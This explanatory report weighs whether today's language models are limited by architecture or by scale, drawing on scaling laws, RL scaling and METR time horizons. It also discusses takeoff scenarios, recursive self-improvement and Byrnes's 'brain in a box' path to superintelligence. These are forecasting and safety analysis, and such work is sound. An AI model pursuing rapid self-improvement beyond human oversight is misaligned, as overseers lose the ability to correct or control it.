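# Architecture or scale: what limits today's language models, and how fast AI could become superhuman

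## What the two explanations claim, and why they bear on speed

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. These models can now write software and draft mathematical proofs, but they still make mistakes that a competent person would not. Researchers explain these mistakes in two ways. One is that the models are too small or were trained with too little data or computation, and that scaling them up will fix the mistakes. The other is that something is wrong with how the models work or learn, and that no affordable increase in scale will fix it. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Nicholas Carlini mentions both as reasons progress might stop: data, computing power or funding may run out, or transformers, the networks inside today's models, may have a hard limit.

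The diagnosis matters to forecasters, though the following argument for why is too simple. If chips, power stations and fresh data are the only constraint, ability should improve at a roughly predictable pace, because outsiders can watch how fast these are added. If the constraint is instead a flaw in the architecture, a single discovery could remove it at any time. Existing data centres could then run the new method at once (a *compute overhang*), and AI might go from roughly human to far superhuman ability before anyone had adjusted.

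### How a language model works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Each token in the input becomes a list of numbers, and the lists pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, each layer has an attention step, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

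One such run, from input to next token, is a *forward pass*. The numbers that determine the arithmetic inside the layers are the *weights*, or parameters. A transformer with 48 layers and lists of 1,600 numbers (its width) has about 1.5 billion parameters by Kaplan and colleagues' formula (12 × layers × width²), and a forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. The number of layers does not change with the difficulty of the question, so the network runs the same 48 steps for the token after "two plus two is" as for the last digit of a long multiplication.

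The weights start out random. In *pretraining*, the training program runs the network on an enormous body of human text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The *loss*, which measures the error, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, averaged over the text. Computing the nudges takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 23 billion tokens of text, that is about 2 × 10^20 operations.

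*Reinforcement learning* comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a program or a grader scores the attempts, and the training program changes the weights so that high-scoring output becomes more likely. This was once a small final step. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that over the past year the stages after general pretraining, which often consist of reinforcement-learning tasks and curated data, have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, or more.

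Models also produce a *chain of thought*, working text that comes before the answer. Each token becomes part of the input, so later forward passes can build on the results of earlier ones. A 48-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of working has run 1,000 passes in sequence before it begins its answer, so its fixed number of layers limits it much less.

Once developers release a model, its weights normally stay fixed. A user can explain a new idea in a conversation and the model can apply it there, but the next user gets the same network as before. Software can save notes and paste them into later conversations, but this doesn't change the network either. Genewein and colleagues list *continual learning*, meaning lasting gains in knowledge and skill from experience after training, as one of the missing ingredients.

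### What people mean by "architecture" and by "scale"

Critics who blame "the architecture" may mean different things. Some mean the structure of the network, such as its layers, its use of attention, and the choice of a transformer over its rivals. More of them mean the way the system learns, which includes the network structure, the training objective, and the rule by which the weights change, including the rule that they stop changing at release. Occasionally the word covers the software around the model, such as search tools, stored notes, and the loops that turn a text predictor into an agent. For clarity, this report uses *architecture* for the network structure and *learning method* for the way the system learns. A *new method* is a learning method different enough from today's that today's trends may not apply to it.

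This looseness matters because people run together three claims that call for different fixes. A reader separates them in a comment under *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. The first is that scaling up the present setup will never produce human-level generality. The second is that a transformer trained to predict text will never reach it, though the same network might with a different training objective. The third is that a language model built on a transformer will never reach it, though a language model with a different structure or training process might.

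Evidence against one of these complaints may not count against another. Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of a transformer hardly matters when the number of parameters stays the same. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. In the comments on another Byrnes essay, *foom and doom 1*, one reader observed that several rival structures, including Mamba and xLSTM, equal the transformer without substantially beating it, and inferred that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the rivals may share a bottleneck because they share an overall approach. The reply seems right as far as it goes. If every structure performs about the same when trained the same way, network structure is probably not the problem, but the training method still could be.

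"Scale" is almost as vague. It can mean the number of parameters or the quantity of data. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model eight times larger needs roughly five times the data to avoid a performance penalty. Scale can also mean computation, which developers may use for pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer answers. People who report that scaling has stalled and people who report that it continues may both be right if they mean different kinds of scale.

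Reasoning models, which developers train largely by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, can be counted as a gain from scale or from a new method. A believer in scale can point out that the network is still a transformer and that developers mainly spent more computation on reinforcement learning and on answering, while a believer in method can point to the new training objective and the old limit it removed. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, notes that people used to say language models "only think in a single pass". In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists the change with the transformer among landmark discoveries. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead cite an estimate that expresses it in terms of scale, as equivalent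 to ten times more pretraining computation.

Few people argue that nothing needs to change. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe falls short of human-level AI. They class the likely additions, such as continual learning, as evolutions of the recipe, and reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a wholly new network structure or training procedure. Much of the dispute is about whether the missing piece will be an evolution or a paradigm shift.

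### The scaling law

The scale explanation rests on a regularity. Take the loss that a well-run training effort reaches with an amount of computation C, and subtract the part that no model could remove, since even a perfect predictor cannot know which word a writer will choose. The remainder is the *reducible loss*, and over wide ranges it follows a simple formula:

reducible loss = a · C^(−α)

Here a and α are positive constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Kaplan and colleagues originally fitted the whole loss without a constant floor. Later studies added one because it improved the fit, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) identifies that constant with the entropy of the text, its inherent unpredictability.

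The exponent α is small, so reducing the loss takes a lot of computation. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 on small transformers. At that value, ten times the computation removes about 19% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the computation. They also quote an exponent of 0.154 from an earlier study that used different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. At that value, halving the reducible loss takes only about 90 times the computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats the law as a local empirical model, not a theorem, with slopes that differ from one regime to another.

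A better learning method changes the constants. If it lowers a and leaves α unchanged, it cuts the computation needed by the same factor for training runs of every size. If it raises α, the saving grows with the size of the training run, and the method is a *scale-dependent improvement*. The usual measure of an improvement is its *compute-equivalent gain*. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the example of an innovation that halves the computation needed to reach a certain loss, which has a gain of 2.

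Predictable improvement with scale is still weak evidence that the method is the right one. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality*, an online essay, describes an imaginary industry that sorts lists by insertion sort, whose steps grow with the square of the list's length. Spending a hundred times more lets the industry sort a list ten times longer, and this holds at any budget. A sceptic who declared a million-item list impossible would be wrong. But insertion sort takes on the order of a trillion steps to sort a million items, while quicksort, whose steps grow as N log N, takes some 20 million. Read this way, the complaint about method has a strong form, in which some abilities stay out of reach at any size, and a weaker one, in which everything is reachable in principle but at prices nobody can pay. The essay presents the weaker form as more plausible.

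Byrnes makes a related point in a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, where he regrets the word "plateau". Chess engines improve with every version but will never run the world, and language models might likewise keep improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter more. Rising average scores cannot refute this view. The loss is also an average, and the scaling law does not specify which mistakes will disappear as it falls.

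Forecasters often combine hardware and algorithms into one number, *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. As *GATE* (2025) explains, each operation counts for more as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly factors, 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms, and round the product down to a tenfold increase a year. If the effective compute of a single training run grew at that rate, its reducible loss would halve in a little over three years, given an exponent of 0.093. The combined number is convenient, but it treats every better method as extra hardware. That assumes part of the answer to whether architecture or scale is the limit, and it works only while new methods perform as old ones would with more computation.

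### Cause and speed are separate questions

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond the best humans, and its speed is how long that transition takes. People choose different start and end points for it. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes superintelligence as a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. Genewein and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the system outperform thousands of experts working for years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures from an automated coder and, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), expects it to take 1.5 years at full speed to get from there to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, measures from a new method that still looks irrelevant,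 and expects takeoff to last at most two years.

Those last two estimates are close, although the people who hold them disagree about the cause. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, progress is fast because AI systems do AI research on the present path. Someone can also believe that language models will fall short and still expect no jump from their successor. Byrnes also describes a smooth-takeoff view, which he associates with the researcher Paul Christiano, in which the world economy would double over four years before it ever doubled in one.

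| | Gradual | Sudden |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale suffices** | Paul Christiano, as *Foom & Doom 1* presents him: advantages such as size, speed and copying arrive before human level and make up for other weaknesses, so no one step is large. | The *AI 2027* team, as *Foom & Doom 1* presents them: AI gets steadily harder to improve, but the effort that goes into improving it grows faster still. |
| **A new method is necessary** | Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*: laboratories will adopt a new method when the old one stops paying, and it will carry on from there at the same rate. | Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*: the right method is fairly simple and needs little computation, so little work separates its first impressive results from superintelligence. |

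The table classifies arguments more accurately than it classifies people. Christiano fits his cell only loosely because his argument is about technology in general and would still hold if the method changed. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and could be placed in two cells. His "same rate" is the rate of a field that already moves quickly, and "gradual" in his case means without a break in the trend, which is compatible with a short takeoff.

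People can agree on the facts and still favor different explanations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans, in terms of computation, and treats that gap as room for AI-driven improvements in software. Byrnes takes the brain's greater efficiency as proof that a different learning method exists.

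Five factual questions separate the positions more usefully. The first is which failures persist as models grow. Failures that shrink with each generation suggest a shortage of scale, while those that persist suggest a defect in the method. The second is whether a model with fixed weights can learn something new while in use. If written notes and long inputs can substitute for changing the weights, there is much less reason to think that fixed weights, the most popular candidate for a fatal flaw, are one. The third is where past progress came from. If better methods did little without more computation, we should not expect a new discovery to do much without it either. The fourth is whether earlier changes of method brought jumps in ability or continued the existing trend. The fifth is how far superhuman ability lies beyond human ability. If the distance is short, even steady progress will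 cover it quickly, whichever explanation of today's failures is correct.

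## The view that more scale will remove the limitations

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times larger than its predecessor GPT-2 and very similar in design. After seeing a few examples in its input, GPT-3 could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern took this as support for the *strong scaling hypothesis*, which few researchers then held. According to this hypothesis, once researchers have a network structure that can grow, they can simply train larger versions on more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything at once. Gwern attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, where people supposedly expected large models to matter but thought that researchers would first have to find the right algorithms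 piece by piece.

Kaplan and colleagues had published the supporting measurements that January. Loss kept following the same trends at the largest scales they tested, though they noted that it must flatten out before it reaches zero. Dario Amodei, a co-author who now heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, still defends a version of this view.

### Why a small fall in loss might matter

For a training run that divides its computation well between model size and data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted this formula:

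loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

C is the computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10^19 operations, and GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The last column below converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gives to the true next token.

| Training computation | Loss | Typical probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 10 times as much | 1.57 | 21% |
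| 100 times as much | 1.40 | 25% |
| 1,000 times as much | 1.25 | 29% |

Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 11%, so halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. The formula includes no minimum below which the loss cannot fall, so the 11% applies to the whole loss. The lower rows are also extrapolations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compares this curve with a 2022 one by Hoffmann and colleagues. It finds that the slopes are similar up to about 10^22 operations, which is fewer than GPT-3 used, and that the two curves diverge after that.

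The table shows no sudden leap, so the case for scale depends on what a model learns from the last small reductions in loss. Gwern argues that "the final few bits are the most valuable bits", and follows a model through training to show why, measuring its error in bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces the error from 8 bits to about 5, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. After that the gains look tiny. Always choosing the right pronoun for a character called Janelle reduces the error by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any human reader would notice the mistake. Remembering ten sentences later that somebody has died reduces it by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern estimates that people reach about 0.7 bits, and a model would learn most of what we would call reasoning between the point where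 it merely sounds fluent and that level.

The same averaging explains how a smooth loss can hide uneven gains. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. The model has gone from useless to reliable at addition, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0005. Gwern also suggests why such a change might be abrupt. A network that has seen few sums does best by memorising them. As it sees more, the memorised table grows too large, and at some point a general procedure for adding becomes simpler. Hundreds of these switches at different times could add up to a smooth curve.

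Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively, even though its loss had followed the forecast. Gwern's essay also overstates how much the loss fell as those abilities appeared. It gives a drop of about half, from 3.3 for GPT-2 to 1.73 for GPT-3, but the GPT-2 figure is in bits and the GPT-3 figure appears to be in the natural-logarithm units of the table above. In those units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the loss fell by roughly a quarter. If anything, this correction strengthens the argument, because a smaller improvement in prediction brought the same new abilities.

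An early critique, *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted that the loss would keep falling but predicted that this would matter little. It expected bigger models to produce text that sounds like abstract reasoning more readily, without much coming of it. That forecast has held up poorly, since language models now complete programming jobs that take a person hours. It may still have been right about text prediction alone, because developers had added something else by the time models could do such work.

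### Reinforcement learning and longer answers as scale

That addition was reinforcement learning, which people who favour scale count as another form of scaling. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Amodei as saying that the thing being scaled changes from time to time, or that "a new type of scaling" is added to training. From 2020 to 2023 developers mainly scaled pretraining. In 2024 they began to scale the reinforcement learning that teaches models to write chains of thought.

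The label is fair if reinforcement learning improves predictably with computation, as pretraining does. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time to find out. They fitted the share of problems a model solves, R, to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share that the model solves before this training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the largest run closely matched the run's results up to 100,000 hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that curves extrapolated reliably to twice the computation in mathematics, with more scatter in coding and planning. These extrapolations are short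 compared with the many orders of magnitude over which the pretraining law has been observed.

Pretraining still matters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's pretraining loss predicts its performance after reinforcement learning more closely than its performance before it. A model with a lower loss seems to have more potential for reinforcement learning to bring out.

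The ceiling is harder to reconcile with the scale view. Khatri and colleagues found that different training recipes have different ceilings, and that they could raise theirs from 0.52 to 0.61 with a small repair, computing the network's last step at higher numerical precision. More computation under the old recipe would never have reached 0.61. More scale therefore works only if people keep repairing the recipe, which they do in practice. Supporters of the scale view can still reasonably call this repair a bug fix, since the network and the objective stayed the same.

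The third kind of scale is the length of the answer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. When o1 used a hundred times more computation to answer, its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from about 20% to about 80%. The gain required no retraining, but the extra computation is needed for every question.

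### Scaling only as far as AI research

Many people who expect a lot from scale don't believe the strong hypothesis. They think models only need to improve until they can do AI research, and can then help find whatever is still missing, including a new method. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* depends on models contributing to AI research in this way.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the longest argument for this view. It reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much weaker at choosing which experiment is worth running. It concedes that today's training methods and architectures may never supply that judgement. But it argues that ideas as large as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already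 does well. It adds that even if Claude's judgement never improves, each human researcher could direct far more of this work.

This version is harder to refute than the strong hypothesis, because a critic who finds a persistent failure must also show that it would stop AI research, and many embarrassing mistakes wouldn't. But it no longer claims that scale itself removes the limitations, only that scale produces AI researchers who might. If finding a new method requires the judgement that models lack, the plan stalls. Anthropic considers such a stall possible but unlikely, because every capability it can measure has followed the same rising curve, and it has "not yet seen that curve bend".

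### METR's time horizons

The best-known of these curves comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models a collection of software tasks and records how long human experts take to complete them. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the human time at which the model should succeed on half its attempts. A 12-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, not that the model works for 12 hours.

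*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the milestones. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's later update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, and Anthropic puts it at roughly four. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, and doubling every four months multiplies it by 8. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach a working month, about 167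 hours, in spring 2027 if it doubled every four months, and a year later if it doubled every seven.

The measurements are now too imprecise to show which rate is right. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR could not set a firm upper limit on its ability, and the confidence interval for its time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. That uncertainty alone could put the date in the faster forecast anywhere between July 2026 and October 2027. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Lee concludes that the recent acceleration may be real or a statistical artefact.

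Success half the time is also a low standard. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR gave the model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Anthropic replies that the trend looks the same at 80%, which would mean that models will still meet the stricter standard, only later. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the tasks themselves, pointing out that a program can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few punish mistakes. He also thinks the human sample is too small and too biased to support the chart's scale. He nevertheless quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and nobody seems to have a better one.

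The trend alone doesn't show what caused the recent gains, because developers increased computation, improved their algorithms and added tools at the same time. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the gain probably came from tools around the models, such as code interpreters and automatic checks, rather than from larger models.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to isolate scale by comparing training computation with time horizon within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes several sizes of model built with nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic axes the points lay close to straight lines with a common slope, which accounted for 91% of the variation within the families. This is better evidence for scale than the headline chart, since tools and algorithms barely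 changed. But it is limited, because it covers only two families, most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks, and the lines flatten somewhat at the top. The flattening may come from training the larger models on too little data for their size, and correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

### What the next factor of ten costs

Even if scale works, it may become too expensive. Ord makes this argument about reinforcement learning, using the same OpenAI chart. A hundred times more computation for answering raised the score from 20% to 80%, whereas a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half the first, so reinforcement learning needs about twice as many tenfold increases in computation for the same improvement. At that rate, 10,000 times more training matches 100 times more computation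 for answering.

He then estimates what it would take to match the improvement from one generation of GPT models to the next, with each generation using about 100 times the pretraining computation of the last. Earlier estimates suggest this would take about 1,000 times more computation for answering, which by his ratio corresponds to a million times more reinforcement learning. Part of the reason is that reinforcement learning teaches a model little per operation. The model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, whereas in pretraining it learns from every token.

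Developers could ignore the poor return on reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of the total training cost. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought in October 2025 that the leading companies had nearly reached this point and that one more cheap tenfold increase might remain. After that, developers could mostly buy only longer answers, which give a model more time to think without making it more intelligent.

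Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs, but disputes the rest of his argument. OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis, and Ord reads his slopes from a handful of points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Performance climbs more than twice as steeply with the recipe from Khatri and colleagues as with a common alternative, though at much smaller scales than o1's training. The price of a given level of ability also falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer one needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost.

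These are good reasons not to expect a stall on Ord's schedule, and the rise from 3 hours to at least 16 on METR's measure after GPT-5 fits them. But Epoch AI's reply relies mostly on better algorithms and cheaper hardware, so it supports continued progress better than it supports the idea that computation alone will deliver it.

The older worry is a shortage of data. One of Gwern's reasons for doubt was that the subtler skills might need more text than exists. In Kaplan and colleagues' fits, ten times more text lowers the loss by about 20% when text is the bottleneck. A better network may not help much here. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how fast the loss falls as data increases, using only two properties of the text: how quickly longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token, and how quickly the correlation between tokens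 fades with distance. The prediction matched trained models with no further adjustment. If this holds generally, the slow improvement is inherent in learning from text rather than caused by bad architecture, and a new architecture won't solve a shortage of text either.

Reinforcement learning eases the shortage because the model generates its own attempts. It still needs problems with checkable answers, but developers can reuse them. Khatri and colleagues, for example, scaled up training by repeatedly going through the same set of about 53,000 mathematics problems.

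Chips and electricity set a harder limit. Anthropic says that chip production, power grid expansion and the bandwidth between machines could become constraints before the models themselves stop improving. Ord calculates that a million times the training computation of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would require five data centres for every chip in the data centre that trained it, and five years of the world's electricity. The near-term evidence is more favourable. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months. METR said that it had changed its mind about these obstacles several times and had no confidence in the conclusion.

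### How fast progress would be

Without AI-led research, the scale view implies a steady climb that slows when computation does. Whitfill and colleagues derive this from two assumptions. The first is that the time horizon depends on effective compute. The second is that algorithms improve through experiments, which also use computation, while new ideas become harder to find. If the horizon and computation have both grown at constant rates, as they roughly did from 2019 to 2025, then:

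growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computation

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training computation grows by 1%, λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. All three are constants, so halving the growth of computation halves the growth of the horizon, and a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months. OpenAI's spending projections implied that computation would grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, models would complete half of month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

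The 2029 date already looks late if horizons are doubling every four months. More importantly, the model leaves out research labour, so it assumes that AI systems won't speed up their own development. METR's study suggests that they have begun to. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast). It was confident that faster growth in computation was not the reason, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though very uncertainly. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

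Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's result as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and thinks that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, could be less than a year away. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data on its own research work to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The length of real tasks that AI could complete there with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. METR's and Naam's findings are compatible, because METR's estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that it may exaggerate the real improvement. If Naam's messier tasks are the better guide to research, the acceleration will be smaller than Zvi expects.

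A speedup that stayed at twofold would also leave progress gradual, with each year bringing what two years brought before. A takeoff as short as the one in *AI 2027* requires the speedup to keep growing as the models improve. Anthropic expects that if AI systems take over the whole process, the pace will depend on how much computation they have and how quickly they find ways to use it more efficiently.

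## The view that a new method will bring a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes also expects a short takeoff, but one in which language models play almost no part. *Foom & Doom 1: Brain in a box in a basement* (June 2025) defends a scenario that was common among people who worried about AI ten or twenty years ago. In this scenario, a small team with little hardware builds a program that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent before most people have heard of it. Byrnes knows that most of his colleagues now find this laughable. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence.

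His conclusion depends on six claims, and he supports some of them much better than others.

| Claim | What Byrnes offers for it in the essay |
|---|---|
| A learning method far better than today's exists. | An argument: the human brain uses one. |
| That method is fairly simple. | An argument from the small genome and the uniform structure of the cortex. |
| Language models will never reach superintelligence. | Assertion. He says that he won't argue for it there. |
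| Training the new kind of AI takes about one gaming graphics chip. | A guess, with a pointer to his earlier writing on how much computation the brain does. |
| Between 0 and 30 person-years of research separate its first impressive results from superintelligence. | An argument that nothing would cause a longer delay. The number itself is a guess. |
| The passage takes between 0 and 2 years. | An inference from the small amounts of research and computation. |

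### The brain as proof that another method exists

Byrnes starts by observing that no AI can yet write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. People do this without help from any higher intelligence, so some learning method must be capable of it. He attributes the ability mainly to the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He regards the whole sheet as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random, like an untrained network.

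He thinks this algorithm has a "simple(ish) core" because the instructions for building a brain have to fit into a rather small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet the human brain invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which resembles anything our ancestors did on the savannah. He doesn't think a collection of tricks for particular tasks would have done that. In his view, language models lack this core, and developers compensate with vast amounts of computation and engineering.

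He argues that nobody has found the core yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do. If one of them were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into a simulation that would see, talk and run companies, but the existing simulations are only toy models.

If Byrnes is right, AI would also spread through the economy without anyone having to adapt it to each new use, such as industrial design. Similarly, a person at the controls of an unfamiliar robot gets better within hours, without anyone redesigning the person's brain first. Many economists instead expect human engineers to do the adapting, and many people who expect a lot from language models think that AI systems will take it over.

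It is hard to deny that the brain proves some better method possible, but it is less clear whether that method is very different from today's. One reader of the essay cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine learning has already "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another reader, who has worked on models of the basal ganglia (a group of structures beneath the cortex), suspects that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that language models lack the structures beneath it. The missing piece would then be an addition to a language model, a much less dramatic prospect than a wholly new method. In reply to a similar suggestion, Byrnes says that AI researchers already know about the brain's other components and use them where they help. The disagreement is about how the cortex works, which Byrnes himself says nobody knows.

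### Why the new method would look useless for so long

Language models became impressive quickly because pretraining teaches them to imitate human text. Byrnes points out that a model's predictions directly become its actions, which doesn't happen in people. Someone who hears a sentence still has to work out how to move the larynx to produce it, and someone who hears a baffling remark usually says "huh?" instead of repeating it. Imitation gives a model the results of centuries of human thought without having to work them out itself. But imitation is naturally limited to what people already know, and Byrnes doesn't see how it could take AI much further.

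Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works, whether or not a person has ever written it. Byrnes responded to this objection in a March 2026 interview, Doom Debates' *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*. He described research in which a model before reinforcement learning could usually find, within a thousand attempts, the answer that the trained model gave on its first. By that measure, reinforcement learning would add about 10 bits of information, enough to pick one option out of a thousand. He estimated that pretraining contributes hundreds or thousands of bits, because a random network has less than one chance in a googol (10^100) of writing a correct answer. In a later post, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, he argues, according to one reader's summary, that imitation supplies the reasoning strategies and reinforcement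 learning perhaps teaches the model when to use each.

This is a good reason to think that most of what a model knows comes from human text, but a weaker reason to expect a ceiling. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries is useless for most purposes, while one that succeeds on the first try is valuable, so the 10 bits that separate them may matter more than the many that came before. Gwern made a similar argument about the last small reductions in loss. Byrnes also said that he doesn't know what the laboratories do in private.

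The method Byrnes expects would have no such head start. He compares it to the deaf children in Nicaragua who created Nicaraguan Sign Language with no grammatical language around them. A language model trained on text without any grammar would not do the same. A system that learns as the children did has to build its understanding from nothing. For most of that time it is worse than a chatbot that anyone can use, so it earns little money and attracts little attention. People will notice it only when it can do something that language models can't. By then it must already use language and do original intellectual work, and every obstacle to superintelligence that Byrnes can imagine would have stopped it earlier. He expects it to pass human level with some extra training and very little extra research, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did after teaching itself to play Go.

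Liron Shapira, who conducted the interview, compared language models to aeroplanes and the next method to rockets. Byrnes added that inventing a heat-shield tile does nothing for aeroplanes. Similarly, a working part of the new method wouldn't improve a language model, so people would dismiss it. In the essay, Byrnes compares the method's likely status shortly before superintelligence to that of probabilistic programming today, which has a few commercial uses and some enthusiasts but hardly any other followers.

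On this account, his 0 to 30 person-years begin when the method first does something visibly intelligent, such as helping with AI research or opening a large new market, and many people come to believe that it leads to human-level AI. The estimate excludes all the earlier work, which could take decades. It is therefore less extreme than it first sounds, though the rest of the world would have very little warning.

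### One gaming chip, and the chips already in place

Byrnes's low estimate for computation is the least supported of his numbers. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, mostly during 2022. He expects the new method to reach human level from a random start with a thousandth of the computation developers were using then, which would be about 2 × 10^22 operations. He guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could run such a system at human speed and also train it, though training might take many months. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten H100s, the Nvidia chips common in data centres, and finish in a couple of weeks. His figures roughly agree. An H100 performs at best about 10^15 operations per second, so ten of them would need about 23 days for 2 × 10^22 operations.

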